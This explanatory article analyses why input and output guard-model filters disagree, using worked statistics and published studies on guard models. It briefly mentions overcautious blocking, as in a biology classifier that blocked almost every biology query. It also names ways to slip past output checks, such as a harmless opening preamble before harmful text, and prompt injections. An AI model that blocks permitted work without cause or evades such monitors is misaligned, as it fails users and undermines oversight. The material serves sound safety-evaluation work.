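# Why separate input and output filters disagree about the same AI conversation, and whether they can be coordinated

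## What are input and output filters, and what counts as a disagreement between them?

Input and output filters are automated safety checks on an AI model's conversations. The input filter judges what a user sends before the model answers. The output filter judges what the model writes, either before the user sees it or while it appears on the screen. Both are usually guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a text breaks a safety policy, a written set of rules defining which content counts as harmful. Guard models are often fine-tuned language models, but they don't chat or answer questions.

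*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) says that most production deployments of language models now use guard models on both inputs and outputs, though it gives no count. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and the chip maker NVIDIA, shows that some products screen both and others only one. The case for using both is that each filter can catch things the other cannot. Blocking a request early saves the cost of running the main model, but an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity, where a check on the question alone would miss that the answer drifts, several paragraphs in, towards instructions for making a poison.

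### One exchange from prompt to user

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is dangerous. The model replies that the general maximum for an adult is 4,000 mg in 24 hours, but that some products have a lower limit and the label takes precedence. It adds that anyone who has taken more should get medical help at once, even if they feel well. The prompt and response together make up one exchange.

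The advice is cautious because the general maximum does not override lower limits for particular products, and published limits vary. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about over-the-counter medicines, gives the same general maximum, while the examples in *SAFE* (2025), a paper on tracing chatbot answers to their sources, include daily maximums from 2,000 to 4,000 mg. The example matters for the filters because the question contains the vocabulary of overdose, but the answer helps nobody come to harm. Lenin and colleagues cite a nurse asking about overdose thresholds as an example of a legitimate request that a guard model tends to get wrong.

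*How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, published by Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes how filters handle an exchange on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers language models. The input filter first checks the prompt against all the customer's configured policies in parallel. If it flags the prompt, the user receives a preset blocked message and the service discards the main model's run. If the prompt passes, the output filter checks the model's response. If that filter flags the response, the service replaces it with another preset message or masks the sensitive parts. Otherwise, the service delivers the response unchanged.

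An input filter that runs before the answer exists can read only the prompt. An output filter may read the response alone, or the response together with its prompt. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, define the two standard tasks accordingly. Prompt classification estimates $p(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a safety label $Y$ given the user's text $X$. Response classification estimates $p(Y \mid X, R)$, where the guard also has the response $R$. The prompt can settle the matter, since a reply that opens with "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless or not depending on what the user asked for. HaloGuard 2.0, the output filter that Lenin and colleagues built, therefore takes the prompt as context but scores only the response. (An exchange classifier is a single guard model that judges the response in this way while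 the main model is still writing it.)

A filter also has a target, which is what its developers trained it to predict. Whether a prompt asks for harm and whether a response does harm are different targets, even under one policy. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) labels the two separately. The prompt label is fixed before any model answers. The interaction label covers the prompt and a particular model's response, so it can change when another model answers the same prompt.

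### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A guard model's verdict starts as a number. Liu and colleagues describe how to obtain it from a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". Before the model produces either word, it assigns each one a raw value, called a logit. The score is the share of the "unsafe" word after exponentiation:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

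The filter flags the text if $s$ is above a threshold the operator or developer chose. Lowering the threshold makes the filter flag more harmful text, but also more harmless text.

Products differ in how they score and flag text. HaloGuard 2.0 gives a new score after every token (a word or part of one) of the response, and it flags the response if one score reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. Microsoft's cloud filters sort text into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high), according to the company's *Content filtering overview*. By default, they filter prompts and responses rated medium or high, and customers can configure the prompt and response filters separately.

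Two rates describe how well a filter performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. (Artificial Analysis reports specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives a clear example of a false positive: asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to a less capable one, though the same question later got a normal answer.

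A filter's measured error rates depend heavily on the test. On WildGuardTest, a public set of exchanges, HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 4.9% of the harmless responses and missed 30.1% of the harmful ones. On another set, Aegis 2.0, it flagged 27.0% of the harmless responses and missed only 7.9% of the harmful ones. The developers reported these figures themselves and chose the thresholds on the same benchmarks, although the overall result was only slightly lower in a check on held-out halves.

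Both rates also depend on the labels used to judge the filter. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard, they attributed 66.6% to the model, 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmark, and 18.1% to a policy that differed from the benchmark's. (Some errors had two causes, so the shares total more than 100%.) By that count, many of the mistakes a benchmark records for a filter are disagreements about the right answer.

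Operators sometimes want a filter to flag harmless text. Anthropic writes its classifiers' policy as a "constitution", a set of rules on what content is permitted or restricted. It launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost every biology query. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the blocked area included a safety margin of content that was very likely harmless. Anthropic later rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Whether blocking a question in that margin counts as an error depends on whether the classifier is judged by harm or by the policy.

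### The four verdict pairs

Two filters disagree about an exchange when both have judged it and only one has flagged it. This definition covers only their verdicts, not whether either filter was wrong. The two verdicts can combine in four ways, and the paracetamol exchange could result in any of them.

| Verdict pair | What the user sees if both filters can block | How the paracetamol exchange could get there |
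|---|---|---|
| Neither flags | The model's answer, unchanged | Both filters treat it as ordinary health information |
| Input only | A blocked message, an error, or an answer from another model | The question scores as a sign of self-harm; the advice scores as safe |
| Output only | A replaced, masked or broken-off answer | The question passes; the dose figures push the answer over the threshold |
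| Both flag | The same as for "input only" | Both filters react to the vocabulary of overdose |

The details differ between services. With Microsoft's filters, a flagged prompt makes the call fail with an HTTP 400 (bad request) error. A flagged response comes back marked "content_filter", usually without any text. If the application streams the answer, showing the text piece by piece, the user keeps whatever arrived before the filter stopped it.

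Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that, for some topics, the service re-runs a blocked request on a less capable model, which may still answer it, and shows a notice. The service blocks other requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. A block can come before the answer starts or partway through it.

A refusal by the main model is separate from a block by either filter. If the model had declined to discuss paracetamol at all, the output filter would have judged a harmless refusal, and the exchange could still count as "input only". Records can make refusals and blocks hard to tell apart. In Anthropic's API, both a classifier's block and the model's own refusal have the stop reason "refusal", and a developer has to check another field to learn whether a classifier was responsible.

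Ordinary records have a worse gap, because no response reaches the output filter when the input filter blocks a prompt. The output filter then gives no verdict, so "input only" and "both flag" look the same to the user and in the log. The missing verdict is easy to overlook because a log may record a misleading value in its place. For example, *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, from Infor, a business-software company that builds on Amazon's filters, includes a sample record for a blocked request. It lists "input_flagged" as true and "output_flagged" as false, with zero output tokens. A quick reader could mistake this for a disagreement, although the output filter had no response to judge.

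The pair "input flags, output does not" therefore shows up only when the input filter runs without blocking. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a setting for this called detect mode, in which the filter reports what it finds but takes no action. An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* lists a similar "annotate only" setting, open to approved customers. Microsoft's newer documentation offers annotation without blocking for models but not for agents, the systems that use tools on a user's behalf. Researchers can avoid the problem by generating a response to every prompt, whether or not it looks harmful, as Mishra and colleagues did when they had seven models answer each of about 6,000 prompts.

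A missing flag can also mean that no filter ran. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and only an error object in the results shows it.

### A worked example with two equal filters

To estimate how often two good filters would disagree, suppose that 1% of exchanges are harmful and that both filters are meant to catch the same harmful exchanges, each with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so when one filter misses a harmful exchange, the other is no more likely to miss it, and the same goes for false alarms on harmless exchanges. Correlated errors, where the filters fail on the same exchanges more often than they would by chance, change the result. In 100,000 exchanges, 1,000 are harmful and 99,000 are harmless.

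| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 810 | 10 | 820 |
| Input only | 90 | 980 | 1,070 |
| Output only | 90 | 980 | 1,070 |
| Neither flags | 10 | 97,030 | 97,040 |

The filters disagree on 2,140 exchanges, or 2.1%, so their raw agreement is 97.9%. That figure is high mostly because it includes harmless exchanges that hardly any filter would flag. Among the 2,960 exchanges that at least one filter flags, 72% have only one flag. Most of the disagreements (1,960 of 2,140) are false alarms on harmless exchanges.

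Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for what chance would give. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each filter in the example flags 1.89% of all exchanges. Two filters flagging independently at that rate would both flag an exchange with probability $0.0189^2$ and both pass it with probability $0.9811^2$, so $p_e = 0.963$. With $p_o = 0.979$, kappa is 0.42.

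Human annotators also show a gap between raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Mishra and colleagues had two annotators label 1,050 exchanges. One marked 161 as harmful, and the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.57% of the exchanges, but at those rates they would have agreed on about 78% by chance, so their kappa was 0.664.

Kappa changes with the share of harmful items even when the filters stay the same. If half of the exchanges in the example were harmful instead of 1%, raw agreement would fall to 90% while kappa would rise to 0.80. Kappa measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to kappa in a live service, because test sets and real traffic contain very different shares of harmful items. Half of the HarmBench responses on which Lenin and colleagues tested their guard are unsafe, whereas Artificial Analysis reports that roughly 7% of the prompts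 in ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a public chatbot demo, are toxic.

Logs from a blocking system distort the figures further. In the example, the input filter blocks 1,890 prompts. The output filter would also have flagged 820 of these, but the log cannot show this. An analyst who treated "output_flagged: false" as a real result from the output filter would count all 1,890 as disagreements, in addition to the 1,070 "output only" cases. Disagreement would then appear to be 3.0% instead of 2.1%, and kappa would fall to just below zero, which would suggest that the filters agree no more often than chance.

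The operator's rule for combining the two verdicts matters as much as how often they match. Blocking an exchange if either filter flags it gives 99% recall, since harm gets through only when both miss it, and a false-positive rate of 1.99%. In the 100,000 exchanges, this rule stops 990 harmful and 1,970 harmless ones. Blocking only if both filters flag an exchange gives 81% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which means stopping 810 harmful exchanges and about 10 harmless ones. One filter on its own would stop 900 harmful and 990 harmless exchanges.

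An ordinary chain of filters follows the "either flags" rule by default, because each filter can end the exchange alone. Under the "both flag" rule, the main model has to answer every prompt, including the worst ones, before the system can act on the input filter's verdict. If the input filter flagged the prompt, the output filter also has to finish checking the response before the user sees any of it.

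The example's 1% false-positive rate is optimistic, since HaloGuard 2.0's rates on WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0 are well above it. HaloGuard 2.0 also missed about three times the assumed share of harmful responses on WildGuardTest, though it missed slightly less than that share on Aegis 2.0. The example also assumes that the filters' errors are independent, which may not be true of real filters. Even so, the two filters in the example have the same job and the same skill, and their ordinary errors alone make them disagree about most of what they flag.

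### Where disagreements come from

Real pairs of filters can disagree for other reasons too. One filter may be wrong. The two may also have different targets, with one predicting whether the paracetamol question asks for something harmful and the other predicting whether the answer causes harm. Their policies, or the labels developers derived from those policies, may differ on, for instance, whether dose limits count as self-harm content. They may also have different evidence, since the input filter runs without the answer and the output filter may run without the question. Finally, a score of 0.8 may mean a different likelihood of harm from each filter unless both are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

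## Would two filters that never made a mistake still disagree?

Yes, if one judges the request and the other judges the response, because a harmful request can get a harmless response and vice versa. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers to help anyone locked out of their own network, so that exchange does no harm. Another model starts listing the steps. A perfect input filter would flag both exchanges, while a perfect output filter would flag only the second.

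How much this matters depends on how often models respond safely to harmful requests.

### How often the two labels differ

Mishra and colleagues gave roughly 6,000 prompts to each of seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Three were Gemma models from Google, two were Llama models from Meta and two were Qwen models from Alibaba, and they ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt kept the "malicious" or "benign" label of the dataset it came from. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then judged only whether each response complied with a malicious intent. It gave no clear answer on 56 exchanges, which left 41,944.

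Malicious prompts made up 53% of all prompts, but the judge rated only 1,535 responses (3.66%) as harmful. The prompt and response labels matched in 50.46% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.06.

The published totals are enough to rebuild the four combinations behind that figure. Of the 6,000 prompts, 3,178 were malicious, which makes about 22,220 exchanges with a malicious prompt and 19,730 with a benign one. Let $c$ be the number of benign prompts that drew a harmful response. The labels agree when both are bad or both are good, so

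$$(1{,}535 - c) + (19{,}730 - c) \approx 0.5046 \times 41{,}944$$

and $c$ is about 50. The rest follows by subtraction. The table below is arithmetic from the published figures, rounded to the nearest ten.

| | Harmful response | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt | 1,490 | 20,730 |
| Benign prompt | 50 | 19,680 |

(The 56 dropped exchanges could move the smallest number to anywhere between about 35 and 60.)

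Two flawless filters, one trained on each label, would therefore disagree on half of these exchanges. In nearly all of those disagreements, only the input filter would flag the exchange.

The two labels are clearly related, although their kappa is only 0.06. A malicious prompt was more than 20 times as likely as a benign one to draw a harmful response, and about 97% of the harmful responses followed malicious prompts. Kappa is low because malicious prompts are much more common than harmful responses. Even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt, agreement could not have risen above 50.7%, or kappa above 0.07.

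### What the 50% figure depends on

The researchers chose a mix in which about half of the prompts were malicious, and raw agreement depends heavily on that choice. If only 1% of prompts were malicious and nothing else changed, the two labels would agree on 98.8% of exchanges, but kappa would still be only about 0.1. The 50% agreement is therefore not a forecast for a live service, though the weak match between the two labels would persist.

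A more serious problem is that "malicious" covers two different things. The 520 prompts from AdvBench ask for something harmful. The other 2,658 malicious prompts, 84% of the total, come from two collections of prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a system's instructions. An injection need not ask for anything dangerous, and a model can follow one without writing anything harmful. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Much of the largest disagreement in the table may therefore come from comparing a label for manipulation with a label for harm, which is a mismatch of policies as well as of targets.

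The disagreement runs in the same direction without injections, however. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open-weight models 876 plainly harmful requests, none of them injections. The models refused in between 78.5% and 92.5% of their attempts. A perfect input filter would have flagged all of these exchanges, while a perfect output filter would have passed at least the refusals.

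The benign row of the table is a poor guide to how often innocent prompts get harmful answers, which is the case output filters most need to catch. The judge assessed whether a response complied with a malicious intent, so it may not have counted a dangerous answer to a harmless question, like the earlier one about pesticides. The researchers also took some of the "benign" prompts from ordinary requests on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and assumed that all of these were harmless.

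One model, the judge, labelled nearly everything. Two people also labelled 1,050 of the exchanges, and their labels show how much a judgement of harm depends on the reader. Of the 163 responses in this sample that the judge called harmful, the first annotator agreed on 138 and the second on only 94 (calculated from the published agreement rates). The judge also called about four times as large a share of responses harmful in the sample as in the whole corpus, so its accuracy in the sample may not hold for the corpus. But a standard that counted fewer responses as harmful would widen the gap between prompt and response labels. The prompt label matched the first annotator's response label on 61% of the sample, and matched that of the second annotator, who marked fewer responses harmful, on 57%.

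The study also covered only single questions, not longer conversations, and it included no closed or frontier models. A model that refuses more reliably would produce fewer harmful responses to the same malicious prompts, which would lower agreement further.

### The same prompt with a different model

You can't tell from a prompt's label which model will give a harmful answer. Of the 509 prompts in the corpus that drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. At least 84% of the malicious prompts got a safe response from every model.

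On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful responses and no other model did, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to shared training data and methods. Larger models were not consistently safer. The larger Llama and Qwen models were safer than the smaller versions, but the largest Gemma model had the highest rate of harmful responses of all seven models, at 6.19%. The lowest was 1.5%, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

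A perfect input filter built to find malicious prompts would flag 3,178 of the 6,000 prompts, whichever model stood behind it. At these rates, a perfect filter built to predict harmful responses would flag about 90 for the Qwen model and about 370 for the largest Gemma. An operator who switched between those models would therefore have to retrain or replace the second filter.

### How much the response adds

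Since the prompt does not determine the outcome, Mishra and colleagues measured how much a classifier gains from seeing the response. They fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with their full responses, then tested each one with and without the response. The main measures were precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, while random guessing on this test set would give about 0.036, the share of harmful exchanges.

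| Fine-tuned classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, with response | Precision, prompt only | Precision, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.071 | 0.749 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.478 | 0.603 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.576 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.465 | 0.644 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.459 | 0.613 |

All five classifiers did better when they could see the response as well as the prompt. Without the response, more than half of what each one flagged was safe. The large improvement for Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, probably exaggerates the difference. Its developers built it to read both sides of an exchange, and the fine-tuning also supplied both, so withholding the response removed information it had learned to rely on. None of the five had trained on prompts alone, and a model built to forecast from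 the prompt might beat all of the prompt-only results.

The same classifiers scored much worse before fine-tuning. Given only the prompt, WildGuard had a recall of 0.839 but a precision of 0.060. Even a flawless detector of malicious prompts could not have exceeded a precision of about 0.06 on this test, because so few malicious prompts led to harm. A guard model can therefore do its original job well and still score poorly when researchers test it against a different target.

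Much of the gain from seeing the response comes from its opening. Mishra and colleagues cut the responses off at every tenth of their length and scored the classifiers again. With the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of the AUPRC they had with the full text. Four of the five made most of their improvement within the first 10%. Llama Guard's score rose from 0.05 with no response to about 0.78 at 30% and 0.885 with the full response. The researchers set the thresholds using full responses, so classifiers trained for early decisions might do better.

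This makes sense for models that usually announce a refusal or start complying within a few words, but it is less reassuring for models that don't. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that a code model fine-tuned on harmful data often began with a refusal and then wrote harmful text. Among 68 requests where its initial preference for refusing scored between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 had harmful continuations. Models that researchers haven't deliberately damaged may behave better, but as Mishra and colleagues note, an attacker could also ask a model to start with a harmless preamble.

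They also did not run a working streaming check, which repeatedly reads an unfinished response and decides whether to stop it. Their results therefore don't show how many safe answers such a check would interrupt, or how much harmful text a user would see before it stopped a response. A live service also can't tell when 30% of a response has been generated, because the final length isn't known in advance.

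### What a single verdict leaves out

The Wi-Fi exchange involves at least three facts: whether the user asked for harm, whether the response did harm, and whether the model refused. Safety datasets differ in which of these they record, and combining these facts into one "safe" or "unsafe" verdict creates further disagreements.

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *CourtGuard* when they checked their guard system against existing benchmarks. The system uses two language-model agents to argue about whether a response breaks a written policy, and a third to decide. When its verdict conflicted with a benchmark's label, the researchers changed the label only if three human auditors all accepted the system's reasoning. They changed 14.67% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample (22 of 150) and 14.44% in their ToxicChat sample (39 of 270).

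Some of the changes corrected clear mistakes. BeaverTails had an unsafe label on a description of foxglove that mentioned the plant's use in heart medicine and warned that it can be toxic. Other changes arose because the datasets' labels covered different things. Each BeaverTails label covers a question and its answer together, so a harmful question followed by a refusal can count as safe. Some ToxicChat labels could reflect a toxic prompt even though the response was empty and therefore harmless.

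WildGuard's benchmark keeps separate labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. Suleymanov and colleagues call the reduction of these labels to one verdict potentially "lossy". The rule they used for the WildGuard guard model's own three outputs shows why. An exchange is unsafe if the response is harmful, or if the prompt is harmful and the model complied. Everything else is safe. When the response itself is harmless, four different situations become two verdicts:

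| Prompt | Model's behaviour | Single verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Safe | The model turned down a bad request |
| Harmful | Complies | Unsafe | The model went along with the request but wrote nothing harmful |
| Harmless | Refuses | Safe | The user missed out on ordinary help |
| Harmless | Complies | Safe | The user got ordinary help |

The second row can occur because a model can try to comply and fail. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods of judging harm, counts irrelevant and useless responses to harmful prompts as non-harmful, alongside refusals. Under CourtGuard's rule, a useless attempt would be unsafe, but a filter based only on the harm the response could do would pass it. Justified and needless refusals also both get a "safe" verdict, so an operator could not use that verdict to tell whether the main model refuses too much.

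The labels "refused" and "harmful" can also both be true of the same response. Suleymanov and colleagues found responses that opened with a refusal and then gave harmful help. A filter that treats refusal as proof of safety would wrongly mark these as safe.

The audit is better evidence about why labels conflict than about how often they are wrong. It started with cases where CourtGuard disagreed with the benchmark labels, and the auditors saw CourtGuard's reasoning, so they would have missed errors that CourtGuard shared with a benchmark. The corrected labels also favoured CourtGuard. With no change to either model, the accuracy of one CourtGuard version on ToxicChat rose from 72% to 86%, while that of Llama Guard 4 rose from 69% to 77%.

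### Should an input filter judge intent or forecast harm?

An input filter's job can be either to judge what the user is asking for and stop harmful requests early, or to predict whether this particular model will respond harmfully.

The case for judging intent starts with stability. A request for a weapon recipe remains a request for a weapon recipe after the operator changes the main model, adjusts its settings or retrains it. The response may not even be stable for one model. Larsen ran each of his 876 requests 20 times per model, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed outcome at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. One request for harmful instructions got three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. (Some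 of the changes came from the language model that judged the responses, but higher temperatures clearly produced more of them.)

This instability matters because users can try again. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful response, 20 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one. A filter that forecasts a single response would rate that prompt as fairly safe, while one that judges intent would block every attempt.

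Blocking a prompt for its intent also prevents cases where harmful text reaches the user before a check on the response can stop it. Mishra and colleagues argue against rejecting every prompt that looks harmful, but even they suggest keeping such blocks for the most severe categories.

But blocking malicious prompts also withholds safe answers from everyone else. At least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts in their corpus were safe, and some of them would have been useful. The loss is greatest for dual-use questions, where the same information serves legitimate and harmful purposes and the prompt doesn't reveal which the user has in mind. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) presents a way of training the main model to answer such questions as helpfully as it can while keeping the response safe, rather than training it when to refuse. For example, the model may give a partial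 answer without usable instructions. The paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, trained in this way, was safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful than the earlier o3. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that likewise treats safety as a property of outputs.

That work concerns the main model, but it weakens the case for putting a strict input filter in front of that model. Training a model to answer doubtful questions carefully achieves little if a filter blocks those questions first. A forecasting filter would let most of them through. It would also share a target with the output filter, so more of their disagreements would reflect fixable errors.

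It is less clear whether anyone can build an accurate forecaster. The most encouraging evidence comes from asking the main model itself. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four large models predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. Accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell to about 78% and GPT-5.2's fell to between 66% and 69%. GPT-5.2 also made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence level, so a model's confidence does not always show when its prediction is likely to be wrong.

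A forecaster also has to predict more than refusal, since a model that answers may still answer safely. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found separate signals inside models for whether an instruction was harmful and whether the model would refuse it, and the two were not always strongly correlated. Even a filter that recognises harmful requests perfectly may therefore lack the information it needs to predict what the model will do.

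Even an ideal forecaster would sometimes disagree with a perfect output filter. Suppose it knows $q$, the exact probability that the model's response to a prompt will be harmful, but cannot know which response the model will produce this time. If letting a harmful response through costs $C_m$ and blocking a safe one costs $C_b$, the filter should block the prompt when

$$q > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

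If a harmful response is 19 times as bad as a needless block, the input filter should block any prompt with more than a 5% chance of producing a harmful response. It would block a prompt with a 10% chance, even though nine out of ten responses to that prompt would be safe and a perfect output filter would pass them.

For the gravest harms, $C_m$ is so large that a forecaster would block almost any prompt with a real chance of success, much as a judge of intent would. For milder harms and dual-use questions, the cut-off is higher, and blocking on intent alone is hard to defend when the model usually answers safely. An operator can reasonably use both targets if it states which one applies to each category of harm, since otherwise nobody can tell whether an "input only" verdict is a mistake.

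## How much do guard models disagree when they judge the same text?

Having two filters judge the same text removes the kind of disagreement in the Wi-Fi example, but the filters still disagree fairly often. When three well-known guard models judged the same responses for harm, each pair disagreed on roughly 10% to 16% of them.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) used three guard models to score answers to harmful questions: Llama Guard 3 from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard from the research institute Allen AI. The benchmark tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. Five open-weight models responded to 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer,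 and with unrelated harmless documents. Each guard marked each of the 6,920 responses as safe or unsafe.

Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while the two pairs that included ShieldGemma had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. Yet the three models' overall flag rates were fairly close, at 14.1% for Llama Guard, 16.9% for ShieldGemma and 19.6% for WildGuard.

Those figures imply that Llama Guard and WildGuard disagreed on about 9.6% of the responses. Of the responses that at least one of them flagged, 44% were flagged by only one. That share was about 60% for the pairs that included ShieldGemma.

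### How similar totals hide different verdicts

Two guards can flag the same number of responses without flagging the same ones. The rates by harm category show that this is what happened here (a selection of the 20 categories, in per cent of responses flagged):

| Category | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
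| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Assault and battery | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Hate speech | 15.5 | 16.5 | 25.0 |
| All 20 categories | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

ShieldGemma flagged about one of the 400 responses on fraud, but it flagged twice as many responses on chemical weapons as Llama Guard did. Its extra flags on weapons and violence offset the missing ones on fraud and hacking in the overall total.

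Differences between categories are enough to account for around 70% of the disagreement between Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. If one guard flags 14.8% of the fraud responses and the other flags 0.2%, they must disagree on at least 14.6% of them. Adding up these minimums over all 20 categories, weighted by size, gives a minimum disagreement of 9.6% of all responses, compared with only 2.8% if calculated from the guards' overall flag rates. The actual disagreement, worked out from kappa, was about 14%.

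WildGuard flagged more than Llama Guard in 18 of the 20 categories, much as a similar guard with a lower threshold would.

ShieldGemma's low rates on fraud partly result from how the researchers ran it. They gave it four policies, none of which names fraud (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content), and counted a response as unsafe if the score for any of them passed 0.5. They also used the smallest version of the model, with 2 billion parameters, so some of its other differences may come from its size.

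These results don't show which guard was right, because people didn't label the responses for harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a majority vote of the three guards instead. When they read some of the responses that had passed this scoring, they found accurate answers to harmful questions, mostly about historical events and non-violent crimes, which the guards probably should have flagged. They also found that the broad trends were similar whichever guard did the scoring. A guard can therefore be good enough to compare two models over thousands of responses, even though the verdict on any single response still depends on which guard the researcher picked.

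### Categories and policies that don't line up

Guard models use very different lists of harm categories. Artificial Analysis published the instructions it used for each guard in its comparison, and those for NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard list 23 categories, including profanity, copyright, "unauthorized advice" and "needs caution". ShieldGemma has four advertised categories. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has nine, including one for attempts to override the model's instructions that applies only to prompts.

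A guard with a category for unauthorised advice could flag the dose limits in the paracetamol answer. Qwen3Guard has no such category, so it could flag the answer only under another one, such as self-harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left specialised advice out of their benchmark because, in their view, developers often define it poorly and it depends heavily on context.

Two categories with the same name can also cover different things. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for one guard lists a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of a safe request. Qwen3Guard's definition of sexual content includes any sexual imagery, references or descriptions of people, which seems to cover the same scene.

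These differences determine which guard scores higher in a test. The Qwen3Guard technical report (Qwen, 2025) compares several guards' F1 scores on the same public benchmarks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the best possible score is 100. On prompts from Aegis, a dataset with strict labels, WildGuard scored 89.4 and a 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 70.3. On a more permissive dataset from OpenAI, ShieldGemma scored higher, with 82.1 to WildGuard's 72.1. The report attributes WildGuard's drop to flagging too much by the OpenAI dataset's standards.

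A guard can score far worse on a benchmark that covers a category the guard's developers left out. On the Qwen team's set of Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, seven guards from other developers scored between 5.7 and 48.3, while the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 in its stricter setting. The Qwen team wrote both the policy and the test, so the result is weak evidence of the other guards' quality.

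The Qwen report also notes that the benchmarks' policies differ more on prompts than on responses. It suggests this may be because some datasets allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others block any prompt that looks risky. If that's right, the labels already reflect the previous section's dispute about what an input filter is for, and two developers who train input filters on different public datasets may have taken opposite sides without knowing it.

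### How Qwen built a "controversial" class

Because policies conflict, the Qwen team gave Qwen3Guard a third verdict besides "safe" and "unsafe". It labels a text "controversial" when the text's harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. The team had to create this class from about 1.19 million training examples, most of which were labeled only "safe" or "unsafe".

The method relies on a side effect of training. A classifier that sees more safe examples becomes more permissive, because it learns that texts are usually safe and resolves doubtful cases accordingly. In a pilot experiment, doubling the share of safe examples moved some borderline texts from "unsafe" to "safe". The team used this to find the texts near the boundary:

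1. They split the training data into two equal halves, A and B.
2. On half A, they trained two models with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples. One was strict and tended to answer "unsafe", while the other was loose and tended to answer "safe".
3. They ran both models on half B. Where the models agreed, the example got their shared verdict. Where they conflicted, it got the label "controversial".
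4. They swapped the halves and repeated the process, so that no model labelled the examples it had trained on.
5. They split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher to correct labelling mistakes.

(The technical report contradicts itself on the second step. It gives the strict model the extra safe examples, although the pilot found that these make a model more permissive. The two descriptions are probably the wrong way round.)

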